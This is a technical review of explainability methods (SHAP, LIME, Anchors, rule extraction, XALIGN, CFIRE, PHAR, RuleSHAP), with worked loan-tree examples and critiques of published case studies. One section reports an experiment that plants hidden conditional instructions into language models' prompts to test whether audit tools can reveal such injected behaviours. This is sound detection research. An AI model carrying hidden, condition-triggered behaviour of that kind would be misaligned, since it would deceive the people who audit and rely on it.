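The critics at first blamed the Shapley approach itself. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) called it "fundamentally flawed" for explanation, partly because it includes sets of features that it should exclude. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) ruled out the Shapley value for building scores from abductive explanations and used other formulas instead.

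Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, moved the blame to the quantity that SHAP divides up. They keep the Shapley formula but replace the average output with

v(S) = 1 if the case's values for the features in S guarantee the prediction, and 0 otherwise

For Q, only sets that contain both duration and age guarantee 0.22, so those two features score 1/2 each and savings scores zero. A feature now scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant.

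The correction also discards information. P's prediction of 0.82 depends on all three features, so each gets a score of 1/3, and age ties with duration again, as it does in rule counts. If the user sets a tolerance that treats differences of up to 0.05 as the same prediction, P's duration and savings get 1/2 each and age gets zero, so the importance of age depends entirely on the tolerance. Fixing another feature can't remove a guarantee, so the corrected scores are never negative and don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction.

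Computing these scores is difficult for large models. The nuSHAP software estimates them by sampling, and for complex models it checks each guarantee only against a sample of inputs. A feature could therefore look irrelevant because the sample lacks an input where it matters. *The Explanation Game* (2025) describes an implementation of the same idea.

Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP with ordinary SHAP on ten tabular datasets and one image dataset, scoring the similarity of the top five features from 0 to 1. They report "essentially no correlation", but their average scores are more mixed, ranging from 0.05 to 0.43 for boosted trees and from 0.69 to 0.84 for single decision trees. Each type of model was tested on different datasets, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the model. They show that the choice between the two definitions matters in practice, but not which one a user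 should prefer.

### LIME and Anchors on known rules

Lopardo and Garreau (2022), in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, tested a scoring method and a rule method, Anchors, on models whose rules they had written themselves. Anchors, which was developed by the same researchers as LIME, searches for the shortest set of words that preserves the prediction in at least 95% of altered versions of a text.

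One model classified a review as positive if it contained both "not" and "bad", or if it contained "good". For a review with all three words, LIME gave "good" the highest score and gave "not" and "bad" smaller, equal scores. Anchors returned only "good", both for this model and for a simpler one that checked only for "good", so a reader could not have used its explanations to tell the two models apart.

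Both methods are right about this review. "Good" alone is sufficient for the prediction, and so are "not" and "bad" together, so all three words are relevant by the critics' definition. Anchors reports one of these sufficient sets, while LIME gives weight to the words in both. A feature missing from one short rule may therefore still affect the model's prediction.

Anchors' handling of repeated words is harder to defend. When the model required both "very" and "good", Anchors listed both words for a review with four copies of "very" but dropped "very" when there were five. This happened because Anchors removes each copy separately, with a probability of one half, when it samples. At least one copy survives 94% of the time when there are four, just below the 95% requirement, and 97% of the time when there are five. LIME removes all copies of a word together, so repetition doesn't affect it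 here.

Lopardo and Garreau also used linear classifiers for which they could calculate the most important words. LIME recovered these words better than Anchors, which looks for a sufficient set of words rather than the most important ones. The experiments used text, but the simple models were small decision trees, and the difference between one sufficient rule and a full list of contributions also applies to tabular data.

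### What agreement shows

Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when they could easily have disagreed. KernelSHAP and background TreeSHAP estimate the same quantity if they use the same background data, so a match mainly confirms that the software works. LIME differs more, but like background SHAP it ignores correlations between features, so both can rely on the model's behaviour for the same unrealistic applicants. Rules extracted from the trees don't require altered inputs, so their agreement with scores is more informative, though they still reflect whatever the trees learned.

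Using a second model as a check has a similar weakness. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared SHAP rankings across models trained on the same data. The average rank correlation was 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and a linear one, so two tree models may agree partly because they are the same type of model.

Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues (2023) are more optimistic about consensus in *AGREE*. Their method converts each explainer's scores to ranks and gives more weight to explainers that agree with the others. This reduces the influence of an outlier, but the outlier may be the only method that is right. For Q, two versions of LIME with the same edge at 18 months would both show the loan's length raising the risk, and they would outnumber SHAP in any vote.

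Even when explanations agree completely, they describe only the model. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues stress that agreement does not make a model correct, fair or causally valid. Rules, SHAP and LIME could all show that the loan tree treats long loans as risky, but the tree might have learned this from a period when the bank offered long loans mainly to customers already in difficulty.

### Tracing a conflict to its cause

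Practitioners have few established ways to deal with disagreement. In a survey by Krishna and colleagues, 86% of responses described an arbitrary habit, such as choosing a favourite method, or admitted to not knowing what to do. Sarpong and Commey consider the question of which method is correct usually ill-posed, because the methods rest on different assumptions. It is more useful to remove the differences one at a time and see when the conflict disappears:

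1. Confirm that both explanations describe the same model and the same output, whether that is a probability, a log-odds or a decision.
2. Repeat any method that uses random sampling, and ignore differences no larger than those between runs.
3. Check that the rules reproduce the model's predictions for the cases in dispute.
4. Replace rule counts with average outputs weighted by coverage, and look at individual scores as well as signed averages.
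5. Use the same reference cases and the same treatment of correlated features for all the scores, and move LIME's bin edges to the model's thresholds.
6. Change the disputed feature in the model's input, first alone and then together with the features that share rules with it.

The first four steps do not resolve the conflict over Q's savings, because the rules are the loan tree itself and SHAP still gives +0.05. Limiting the reference cases to short loans brings the score to zero, so the choice of reference cases caused the conflict. The last step confirms that the +0.05 came from long loans, the only loans for which savings change the prediction.

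## Displays that show rules and scores side by side

Checking for conflicts one feature at a time, as with Q's savings, takes too long for a forest with thousands of rules. A display that puts rules and scores on the same grid can show an analyst where to look first.

Most earlier displays cover only one kind of explanation. RuleMatrix (2018) draws each rule as a row and each feature as a column, and shows how closely each rule matches the model. iForest (2018) lets users explore the decision paths of a random forest, and VisRuler (2021) lets them compare rules from random forests and boosted trees. Visagreement (2025) shows where scoring methods disagree about individual predictions but leaves out rules.

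Bahavathy Kathirgamanathan, Gennady Andrienko and Natalia Andrienko have been developing a combined display since 2025. Its latest version is XALIGN, which they published with Tatiana von Landesberger in October 2026.

### From rule heat maps to XALIGN

The work began with RuleExplorer, a prototype for exploring large rule sets from *Re-interpreting rules interpretability* (2023). It is unrelated to the matrix display of the same name in *RuleExplorer* (2024). The prototype's main view is a heat map with one row for each class-feature pair. The columns divide the feature's values into equal ranges, and a darker cell means more of that class's rules include that range.

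*A Hybrid Human-Centric approach to combining Rule-based and Attribute based Explanations* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and Andrienko, 2025) adds a red bar to each row. Its length shows the feature's mean SHAP value over the cases that the model assigned to the class. A single bar can't show how the scores change along the feature's range, so the paper suggests averaging within value ranges instead. *Going Beyond Model-Centric XAI towards Human-Centric Explanations* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and Andrienko, 2026) averages the scores this way and adds KernelSHAP and LIME. XALIGN keeps that design and applies it to credit and weather data.

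An XALIGN view explains one class at a time, such as "bad credit risk". It has a panel each for TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME, and all three panels use the same layout:

- Each row is a feature and each column is a bin. A category, such as "no checking account", has two columns, for absent and present.
- The colour of a cell is the mean signed score of the test cases in that bin. Red pushes the prediction towards the class and blue pushes it away, and darker shades mean stronger effects.
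- The size of the square inside a cell is the bin's rule count for the class.
- A grey bar beside each row gives the number of distinct rules that use the feature.

For the loan tree, suppose the class is "default" and a rule predicts it if its output is above 0.50. Only R1 and R2 then count. With the eight equal groups as both test cases and background data, and with LIME's bins matching the tree and a very large bandwidth, the view would contain these values:

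| Bin | Rule count (square) | Mean SHAP value (colour) | Mean LIME score (colour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration over 24 months | 2 | +0.20 | +0.40 |
| Duration 24 months or less | 0 | −0.20 | −0.40 |
| Savings under 100 | 2 | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| Savings 100 or more | 0 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| Age under 25 | 1 | +0.02 | +0.04 |
| Age 25 or over | 1 | −0.02 | −0.04 |

The rules and the scores agree on duration and savings, because both features have large squares on red cells and none on blue cells. The rules test age, but with little effect, and it has squares of equal size on two pale cells.

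The LIME scores are exactly twice the SHAP values, because LIME compares each bin with the other bin while SHAP compares it with the overall average. Comparing shades between panels is risky because on a shared colour scale the LIME panel would look much stronger, even though the two methods agree completely about this model.

One problem with the squares is that a loose condition adds to more of them than a strict one does. If the view divided ages 15 to 75 into ten-year bins, R2's condition "25 or over" would add to five squares and R1's "under 25" to only one.

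### Fishing vessels

The 2025 and 2026 workshop papers both use a random forest of 100 trees that predicts whether a fishing vessel is moving forward, trawling, entering or leaving port, or anchoring. Its nine features describe the vessel's speed, the shape of its path and its distance from port. The data cover 71 vessels off north-west France between October 2015 and March 2016, and the forest's accuracy on test data is 0.97.

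The combined view was most useful where the rules for two classes looked alike. Most rules for forward movement include the lowest range of curvature, a measure of how much the vessel turns, and the rules for entering or leaving port have a similar pattern. But the SHAP bar for curvature was the longest of all for forward movement and very short for port movements, a difference that rule counts alone would not have shown.

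The vessel's minimum distance from port showed the opposite mismatch, appearing in many rules for forward movement but having a low mean SHAP value. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues plausibly suggest that the trees use it to exclude vessels near a port, although distance from port does not define forward movement. In another of their plots, which compares SHAP values for port movements and anchoring, distances below about 0.4 km clearly favoured port movements and longer ones favoured anchoring. Dropping this feature because of its low mean SHAP value for forward movement could therefore make the model worse at distinguishing port movements from anchoring.

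In the 2026 view, agreement was clearest for speed. In all three panels, higher speeds had larger squares and red cells for forward movement.

### A majority vote on curvature

Low curvature counted against forward movement in the TreeSHAP panel but in favour of it in the KernelSHAP and LIME panels, which seemed consistent with the rules. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues found the KernelSHAP and LIME result more plausible, since a vessel moving forward should follow a fairly straight path. They suggest that the TreeSHAP result may reflect a complex interaction that doesn't match intuition.

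An interaction can't explain why TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP differ, because both divide up interactions by the same formula. If their signs differ, the two calculations used different references, the sampling error was large, or the code had a bug. The paper doesn't specify the background data or the version of TreeSHAP. Path-dependent TreeSHAP would be a likely cause, since the order of a tree's splits can reverse the signs of its scores. Running background TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP with the same reference cases would be an easy way to test whether different references caused the disagreement.

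The rules are also weak evidence in this vote because they often include low curvature for port movements too, even though the 2025 display showed that low curvature had little effect there.

The majority could be wrong. In 2025, curvature had the longest SHAP bar for forward movement, but that bar averaged only vessels the forest had classified as moving forward. The 2026 average covers every test case in the bin. Low curvature might raise the chance of forward movement for vessels in open water and lower it for vessels near a port, where a straight path suggests they are entering or leaving. TreeSHAP's negative average could then be correct, and KernelSHAP's average would need explaining.

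Knowing how vessels move doesn't settle the question either, because the forest may have learned something unrealistic. Analysts who trust whichever explanation fits their expectations will miss the cases where the model violates those expectations, which are the ones an audit should find. A direct test would change the curvature in the forest's input for a sample of vessels and check which way the predictions move.

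### Removing implausible rules

The vessel forest contained 9,939 distinct rules. The researchers first removed 113 rules that contradicted others and 311 that were special cases of more general rules with the same outcome, which left 9,515. For the 2025 paper, they removed rules that lacked a feature they considered essential, allowed implausible values or were right less than half the time on the test data. This left 8,956 rules, and they report that the model's overall accuracy did not fall.

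Andrienko, Andrienko and Kathirgamanathan (2026), in *Interactive Visual Exploration of Rule-Based Model Logic*, pruned the same 9,515 rules again with RuleSense, a system that displays rules without scores. This time they itemised what they removed:

| Predicted movement | Reason for removal | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Entering or leaving port | uses neither port-distance feature | 144 |
| Entering or leaving port | sets no limit on minimum distance from port | 353 |
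| Entering or leaving port | requires a minimum distance above 0.92 km | 53 |
| Anchoring | sets no upper limit on speed | 53 |
| Trawling | allows an implausibly high minimum speed | 7 |
| Forward movement | ignores speed and allows almost any direction trend | 2 |

The last number is an inference. They found 23 forward-movement rules that ignored speed, but their totals add up only if they removed just the two rules with implausible ranges.

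The same three researchers pruned the same set of rules twice, leaving 8,956 rules the first time and 8,903 the second, so the result depends on the criteria they choose. They also acted as their own domain experts, relying on what they had learned from earlier work with specialists.

Accuracy fell from 99.35% to 99.33% on 4,798 labelled cases, a difference of one case, which Andrienko and colleagues suspect was mislabelled. They call these cases a test dataset, but it may include the training data. In 2025 the forest's accuracy was 97.33% on the quarter of the data held out for testing. If the forest classified all of its training cases correctly, its accuracy on the full dataset would be 0.75 × 100% + 0.25 × 97.33% = 99.33%, which matches the figure they give for the forest before any cleaning. If the training data is included, a rule that matters mainly for new cases could disappear with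 almost no effect on the measured accuracy.

Even with a clean test, unchanged accuracy wouldn't show that the remaining rules describe the forest. Suppose a bank's forest averages the loan tree with a second tree, which outputs 0.60 for loans over 24 months and 0.20 for the rest, and the bank rejects anyone who scores above 0.50. A 22-year-old with savings of 100 or more who wants a long loan gets 0.42 from the loan tree and 0.60 from the second. The average is 0.51, so the bank rejects the application. An expert who thinks every high-risk rule should mention savings then deletes the second tree's rule for long loans. The remaining rules now give this applicant 0.42, which is low enough to accept, but the forest still rejects the application. If few applicants are affected, the overall accuracy will hardly change.

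This kind of pruning hides what the forest does. Before pruning, 497 rules for port movements set no limit on the minimum distance from port, and an auditor would want to know that. Deleting these rules also makes port distance look more important, because a larger share of the remaining port rules mention it.

If people use the pruned rule set instead of the forest to make predictions, they should recalculate the SHAP values for it. Otherwise the display compares the rules of one model with the scores of another, and the pruning will cause some of the conflicts.

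Andrienko and colleagues are now more cautious about removing rules. They call it "risky" without representative data and treat contradictory rules as a normal result of combining many trees. A machine-learning expert they consulted objected that RuleSense looks at rules in isolation, while the forest's prediction depends on how all the trees vote. The 2026 workshop paper went back to the set of 9,515 rules, which is a better basis for comparison with scores. But that set still counts a rule only once even if many trees contain it, whereas in SIRUS, such repetition is the main sign that a pattern is real. Flagging implausible rules in the display would be safer than deleting them.

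### German Credit

XALIGN's first case study is the German Credit forest of 200 trees. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues tested it on 300 applicants, and it was 75.67% accurate. That is modestly better than always predicting "good", which would be right about 70% of the time, since UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019) lists 700 good and 300 bad credits.

They also report an F1 score of 0.840, which combines how many members of a class the model finds with how often it is right when it predicts that class. A score this high is possible only for the "good" class. The score and the accuracy together imply that the forest correctly identified just 35 or 36 bad risks. If about 90 of the 300 applicants were bad risks, the forest missed about 60% of them. All the XALIGN views explain what pushes applicants towards "bad credit risk", so they describe a class this forest is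 poor at recognising.

The rules and the scores agreed most closely on loan duration and credit amount. These features had the largest rule counts and the strongest colours, and long or large loans generally had red cells and larger squares in all three panels. Many rules also supported the positive scores for savings under 100.

KernelSHAP scores were often closer to zero than those from TreeSHAP and LIME. For example, having no checking account clearly lowered the predicted risk under TreeSHAP and LIME but made almost no difference under KernelSHAP. The same happened for some savings categories and for older applicants. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues conclude that the effects of age are weaker than those of duration and amount, or more sensitive to the choice of method. But TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP estimate the same quantity, so a repeated gap between them suggests a difference in settings,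 such as the background data, and may have little to do with age.

The clearest contradiction involved "other installment plans", meaning credit the applicant is repaying elsewhere. All three scoring methods agreed, but the squares showed the opposite direction. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues advise caution but do not look for the cause.

Rule counts can easily produce such a conflict. Suppose a tree uses a single rule to predict "bad" for everyone who has another plan, but divides everyone else into ten groups and predicts "bad" for three of them. The square for "no other plan" is three times as large, even though having another plan is worse. Trees tend to divide large groups more finely, so a large square may only mean that the category is more common. Comparing the average output of the rules for each category, weighted by coverage, would show whether the conflict is real.

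Credit history is an even better test of the idea that domain knowledge can resolve conflicts. According to the scores, having repaid all earlier credits raises the predicted risk, while having a "critical account" lowers it. The data may be at fault, although a banker would probably suspect the model or the scoring methods. The UCI Machine Learning Repository warns that the widely used version of German Credit has "severe errors in the coding information". *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) gives an example from another column, where reversed labels make it look as if fewer than 5% of the borrowers were German. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues used the older version and don't comment on the odd directions. Repeating the analysis with the corrected labels would show whether those directions still look odd.

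### Weather events

The second XALIGN case study compares the ICON weather model with observations of ice in clouds from August to December 2020. It has 2,148 events, each covering a block of time and a range of heights. A forest of 100 trees uses 32 features to predict whether the ice appears in both sources, only in ICON or only in the observations. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues used four-fold cross-validation, which tests the forest on each quarter of the data in turn, but they don't report the forest's accuracy. This makes it hard to judge how much the patterns reveal about ICON's errors.

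The three scoring methods agreed well and differed mainly in strength, but the rules matched them less clearly than in German Credit. For events that appear in both sources, cloud cover had high rule counts in every bin, although its scores varied a lot between bins.

The minimum height of an event had large squares on mostly pale cells for all three classes. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues conclude that the forest depends heavily on this feature, but that the feature doesn't strongly push predictions towards any one class. Neither conclusion follows from the display, because large squares don't establish dependence, as age in the loan tree shows, and strong effects that cancel out can also produce pale cells.

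Cancelling is a particular concern with three classes because their predicted chances always add up to 1, so a feature that raises one must lower another. Height could push some events from "only in the model" towards "only in the observations" and push others the opposite way, so the average would appear pale for both classes. Mean absolute SHAP values would reveal height's influence, as would shuffling the heights among the events and measuring how much accuracy falls.

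### Judging agreement by eye

Kathirgamanathan and colleagues don't calculate how well the panels agree, so the analyst has to judge from the colours and squares. People can often see that explanations differ. When Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists pairs of explanations for the same prediction, in 68% of responses they judged that the two mostly or completely disagreed. But visual judgements also depend on the design. *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets* (2021) found in a user study that people's understanding of rules depends on whether the display lines up the features and how it draws the conditions.

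In XALIGN, the user can change the number of bins, which changes both the colours and the squares. Some matches will also occur by chance. If the signs in the three panels were random, all three would agree in a quarter of the cells. With ten bins each, German Credit's seven numerical features would fill 70 cells, so about 17 would match by chance. Real scores aren't random, but this estimate shows why a few matching cells are weak evidence.

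The view also doesn't show how many cases are in each bin, so a dark cell could represent two applicants or fifty. In German Credit, the strongest red cells were in the high bins for duration and amount, which probably contained few of the 300 test applicants.

Without a measure of agreement, the researchers' general conclusions are also hard to check. In the vessel study, Kathirgamanathan and colleagues link large squares to agreement between the methods for some features, but later link them to lower agreement. Both could be true in different parts of the display, but a reader can't tell which pattern is more common. They also conclude that the methods are more trustworthy where the scores are large, because the methods agree more there. The higher agreement is partly arithmetic, since a little noise can reverse the sign of a score near zero but not of a large one.

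One simple measure would be the share of test cases in bins where two panels have the same sign. For the comparison with rules, the squares could show coverage-weighted average outputs instead of counts. Andrienko and colleagues defend counts because they require no data, and because coverage can hide an implausible rule that affects few cases but matters for safety. These are good reasons to use counts when searching for strange rules, but they are less convincing for a display that already needs test cases to calculate the scores.

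### The untested refinement step

In the last step of the workflow, analysts use domain knowledge to resolve the contradictions. They might correct labels, change or remove rules, or give less weight to a scoring method that repeatedly conflicts with the others and with what they know. They then check the display again to see whether there are fewer contradictions. The XALIGN case studies stop before this step, and the three experts who evaluated the tool interpreted a model but did not try to improve one.

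There is therefore no evidence yet that finding a contradiction in XALIGN leads to a better model. A drop in contradictions wouldn't prove that the model had improved, because some of the proposed changes reduce them automatically. Excluding TreeSHAP would remove the conflict over curvature without changing the forest, and deleting the rules that conflict with the scores would have a similar effect.

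The vessel pruning comes closest to a test, but it measured only whether removing rules did harm. A stronger test would start with a known fault. For example, researchers could reverse the savings labels for some applicants in a bank's training data, train a forest and ask analysts to find the problem. Some analysts would use the combined display, and others would see only the rules or only the scores. The researchers could then retrain the forest with each group's corrections and compare the retrained forests' accuracy on new applicants whose labels were correct.

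## Algorithms that merge rules and scores

A combined display leaves the analyst with two explanations to reconcile. Using one kind of explanation to produce the other gives a single result. TreeSHAP and WOODELF calculate scores from the rules on a tree's paths, while CFIRE, PHAR and RuleSHAP use scores to build rules or guide the search for them. Developers of the latter three tested them on neural networks, including language models, which have no paths to read rules from. They did not test them on forests or boosted tree models, although two of the three methods use trees to form their rules.

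### From important features to global rules

Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025), in *CFIRE*, turn the scores for many single cases into one set of global rules. Their algorithm handles each class separately:

1. It takes the cases that the model assigns to the class and scores their features with a method such as KernelSHAP or LIME.
2. It marks a feature as important for a case if the feature's score makes up more than 1% of the total size of the case's scores.
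3. It searches for sets of features that are important together in at least 1% of the class's cases. It keeps only "closed" sets, which can't take in another feature without losing some of those cases.
4. For each set, it draws the smallest box around the feature values of the cases behind it. If the box also contains cases from other classes, a small decision tree divides it.
5. It repeatedly picks the box that covers the most remaining cases, until the chosen boxes cover the class. Each box is a rule.

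In the loan tree, suppose the bank rejects everyone above 0.50 and KernelSHAP uses the eight equal groups as background data. P's scores are 0.25 for duration, 0.15 for savings and 0.02 for age. Age makes up 4.8% of the total, which is above the 1% cutoff, so it counts as important, as it does for every other applicant. The rejected applicants all have long loans and low savings but can be any age. The rule for rejection might therefore read "duration 25 to 60, savings 0 to 99 and age 19 to 75". The age condition appears only because of the 1% cutoff, and a 5% cutoff would remove it.

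The boxes also end where the data end. If the shortest rejected loan in the data ran for 30 months, the rule would start at 30 and miss a 27-month loan that the tree also rejects. Müller and colleagues argue that this caution is justified because nothing in the data supports a claim about the model outside the box. That is reasonable for a neural network, but a tree has an exact threshold that anyone can look up.

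To test CFIRE, Müller and colleagues trained 50 neural networks on each of 14 datasets, because some networks are harder to explain than others that perform equally well. They ran CFIRE with each of KernelSHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients, a scoring method for neural networks. For each network, they kept whichever of the three rule sets best matched its predictions on the data used to build the rules. They compared CFIRE mainly with Anchors, after collecting its local rules into a global set.

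A rule set counted as adequate if it had a rule for every class and better-than-chance precision. CFIRE failed to produce an adequate rule set for 13 of the 700 networks. Anchors failed for 564 when it could use only as many rules as CFIRE, and for 65 without a limit. The 564 failures were due as much to the limit as to Anchors. Without the limit, Anchors had a higher F1 score than CFIRE on eight of the 14 datasets, but it needed on average 2.2 times as many rules as the limited version. On a dataset of home equity loans, Anchors without the limit scored 0.89 with 68 rules, while CFIRE scored 0.86 with 14.

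CFIRE's clearer advantages are short rule sets and speed. On a spam email dataset with 57 features, it took about three minutes, while Anchors took more than two hours.

How often CFIRE failed depended heavily on the scoring method. It failed for 95 networks with KernelSHAP alone, 50 with LIME alone and 26 with Integrated Gradients alone. More than half of the KernelSHAP failures came from one dataset, where CFIRE produced adequate rules for only one of the 50 networks.

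Disagreement between scoring methods also carries over into the rules. For one network that predicts blood donations, the LIME-based rules used the time since the last donation to identify people who would donate, while the rules based on Integrated Gradients used it only to identify people who would not. Both rule sets had F1 scores of about 0.90, so fidelity could not show which one used the right features. CFIRE's way of choosing between scoring methods has the same weakness, because it favors rules that match the network's predictions, and the experiment had no record of which features the networks used.

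The final rules also sometimes include features that did not score as important. On one breast cancer dataset, only 31% of the features in the applicable rules were important for the case according to LIME. With KernelSHAP, the average share was above 70% on every dataset.

### Interval rules for time series

Scores are especially hard to read for time series, such as heartbeats, where every moment is a separate feature. Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa (2025) developed PHAR for such data in *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR*. PHAR produces one rule for each case. It keeps the time steps with the largest SHAP or LIME scores, randomly varies their values around the original ones, and queries the model to find a range for each step that preserves the predicted class. The rule joins these ranges with "and".

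PHAR can then fuse the rules from SHAP, LIME and Anchors for the same case:

- Intersection keeps only the conditions that appear in every rule and narrows their ranges to the overlap.
- Union keeps every condition and widens the ranges of shared ones.
- Weighted selection keeps the conditions with enough support from the better rules.
- Lasso selects a small number of conditions by sparse regression.
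- Best picks one of the original rules, for example the one with the highest confidence.

Confidence here is the share of covered cases that the model assigns to the rule's class. Union usually makes a rule narrower, because a case must meet all the pooled conditions.

Mozolewski and colleagues trained neural networks on 43 datasets, but they could compare Anchors with both SHAP and LIME on only ten. The table gives the median results for those ten, without separating the fusion methods. The overall score is confidence multiplied by coverage, scaled down if a rule is weak or has more than ten conditions.

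| | Anchors | LIME and SHAP | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Coverage | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Conditions per rule | 1.6 | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| Overall score | 17.3 | 5.8 | 7.6 |

The differences in confidence could be due to chance, but the others were statistically significant. Mozolewski and colleagues say PHAR covers more cases than Anchors, but these results contradict that. They tuned PHAR's settings on the test data, so its performance on new data may be somewhat worse.

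Fusion works better for shortening rules. Across all experiments, lasso cut the median number of conditions from 10.7 in the unfused rules to 5.1. Confidence rose from 0.84 to 0.88, and coverage hardly changed.

A rule's high confidence can mean little if the rule covers very few cases, as happened with explanations of one heartbeat from the ECG200 dataset. Anchors gave a rule with two conditions, 90% confidence and 20% coverage. The SHAP rule had 14 conditions and the LIME rule had 36, and each had 100% confidence and 2% coverage. The test set had 50 heartbeats, a quarter of the dataset's 200, so 2% is a single heartbeat, the one being explained. The SHAP and LIME rules had only one time step in common, so their union had 49 conditions, and it still covered only that heartbeat.

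Mozolewski and colleagues did not ask medical or other experts to use the rules, and they did not check whether similar cases get similar rules. They acknowledge that unstable SHAP or LIME scores would make the rules worse.

### Using SHAP to guide RuleFit

RuleSHAP doesn't convert scores into rules directly. In Sovrano (2025), in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, it is a version of RuleFit, which grows boosted trees and uses the lasso to select rules from their paths. SHAP influences both stages:

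1. The method calculates SHAP values for all cases. For each feature it adds the mean absolute value to the standard deviation of the absolute values, then rescales the results into weights that sum to 1.
2. It grows boosted trees that consider roughly one feature at each level, drawn at random according to the weights. Features with high SHAP values therefore appear in more of the candidate rules.
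3. It selects rules with a modified lasso penalty, α Σⱼ |aⱼ| ÷ (ρⱼ + ε). Here aⱼ is the coefficient of rule j, ρⱼ is the average weight of the rule's features, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero.
4. It ranks the selected rules by the size of their coefficients. RuleFit's usual ranking also depends on coverage, which pushes down rules that apply to few cases.

With the eight equal groups, the loan tree's weights would be 0.60 for duration, 0.36 for savings and 0.05 for age. A rule about long loans and low savings would have an average weight of 0.48. Adding an age condition would lower the average to 0.33 and raise the penalty by about 43%. A rule about age alone would have ten times the penalty of the rule about duration and savings. RuleSHAP would therefore be a poor way to check whether the bank uses age.

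Sovrano tested the method on five older language models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Llama 3.1 70B, after giving them behaviours that the method should reveal. Each model first rated thousands of topics in climate, health and gender equality on 11 properties, such as how common or positive they were. The model then explained each topic, and the software added an instruction to the prompt if the ratings met a certain condition. For example, the model had to answer in one sentence unless it had given the topic the highest rating for being common.

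The explanation methods received only the ratings and some measurements of the answers, such as length, readability and subjectivity. SHAP normally queries a model with altered inputs, but nobody can write a prompt for an arbitrary set of ratings, so Sovrano instead used results from existing topics with similar ratings.

There were 14 combinations of a condition and an affected measurement, or 70 tests across the five models. RuleSHAP's top-ranked rule exactly matched the hidden condition in 40 of them, compared with 22 for RuleFit and none for a single decision tree. The average success rates depended on the kind of condition:

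| Hidden condition | RuleFit | RuleSHAP | SHAP alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One limit on one property | 40% | 67% | 40% |
| Limits on two properties together | 32% | 72% | 40% |
| Set that includes separated ranges | 27% | 40% | 37% |

SHAP had an easier task because it only had to rank a relevant property first, not find a threshold, but it succeeded less than half the time. The weights evidently helped even without a strong SHAP ranking, perhaps because RuleSHAP also gives some weight to properties further down the list.

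RuleSHAP's lead over RuleFit nearly disappears under a looser test, which measures whether the top rule picks out the same topics as the hidden condition. The median correlation was 0.76 for RuleSHAP and 0.75 for RuleFit. RuleFit was therefore about as good at finding the affected topics, but it more often described them with the wrong properties or thresholds. The exact rule is more useful to an auditor who wants to know why the answers changed.

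Most of the improvement came from the weighted trees. Removing the SHAP weights from the tree-growing stage reduced the number of exact matches from 40 to 13, which is worse than ordinary RuleFit. Removing them from the lasso reduced it to 33.

This is the best evidence that merging can help, because Sovrano knew the right answers. But the hidden conditions were simple and depended only on the 11 ratings given to the methods, while a real behaviour might depend on something else. RuleSHAP also returned between 943 and 2,316 rules per model, so an auditor who didn't know what to look for would still have a long list to search.

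In a further experiment without hidden instructions, Sovrano used a RuleSHAP rule to select 173 topics on which Llama 3.1 8B tended to write subjectively. Telling the model to be objective lowered the average subjectivity score from 0.53 to 0.15. This shows that a rule can help choose where to apply an instruction, but not that the rule correctly explains the behaviour, since the same instruction might work just as well on other topics.

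SHAP guidance can also be redundant. *Differential Proteomics to Symbolic Rules* (2026) examines a method that uses SHAP values from a linear model to choose proteins for rules about lung cancer. Choosing the proteins by the absolute size of the model's coefficients gave the same rules and predictions. Leaving SHAP out raised balanced accuracy, the average accuracy over the classes, from 0.957 to 0.991 in an analysis of 111 patients, but lowered it from 0.980 to 0.976 in another analysis of 102 patients. Neither difference is decisive with so few patients, but the results give little reason to add SHAP to this kind of model.

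### An earlier approach: remove features first

Before these methods, Contreras, Schumacher and Calvaresi (2022), in *Integration of local and global features explanation with global rules extraction*, used importance rankings to simplify the model itself. They trained a neural network to classify breast tumours from 30 measurements, then ranked the measurements with two methods other than SHAP and LIME. CIU changes the inputs of single cases and measures the effect on the output, while ExpL adds a layer to the network and uses its learned weights. Contreras and colleagues then removed the low-ranked measurements, retrained the network and extracted rules with the tool ECLAIRE.

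| Features kept | Fidelity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Top features under ExpL | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Top features under CIU | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Top features under both | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The higher fidelity is less impressive than it looks because it measures how well the rules match the retrained networks, not the original ones. If a bank removed age from its model, retrained it and extracted rules, the explanation would leave out age even if the original model relied on it. The test set also had only about 114 tumours, so the gap between 0.91 and 0.98 is about eight cases from a single split of the data.

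The last rule set used one measurement, the number of concave points in the outlines of the cell nuclei, averaged over the three highest values. When Contreras and colleagues removed that measurement and retrained the original network, its accuracy fell only from 96% to 95%. Other measurements evidently carry much the same information, so a different ranking could have led to different rules that worked about as well.

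### The loss of an independent check

Rules taken directly from a tree can expose a mistake in the scores because they don't depend on the scores. Rules built from scores are much less useful for this. If CFIRE uses KernelSHAP to choose its features, we should expect the same features to appear in its rules and in the KernelSHAP scores, so this agreement isn't independent evidence.

Some errors in the scores do not reach the rules. CFIRE and RuleSHAP use only the absolute size of a score, so a reversed sign does not affect the rules. CFIRE also takes its ranges from the data, so a misplaced LIME bin edge would not become a threshold in a rule. Errors about which features matter are harder to remove.

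SHAP can miss a feature that matters, as it does in Létoffé and colleagues' small regression tree. When both of the tree's features are 1, x₁ alone determines the output, but SHAP gives x₁ a score of zero. CFIRE would mark only x₂ as important for that case. RuleSHAP might still find a feature that SHAP underrates, but its trees would rarely split on that feature, and its penalty would disfavor any rule that used it.

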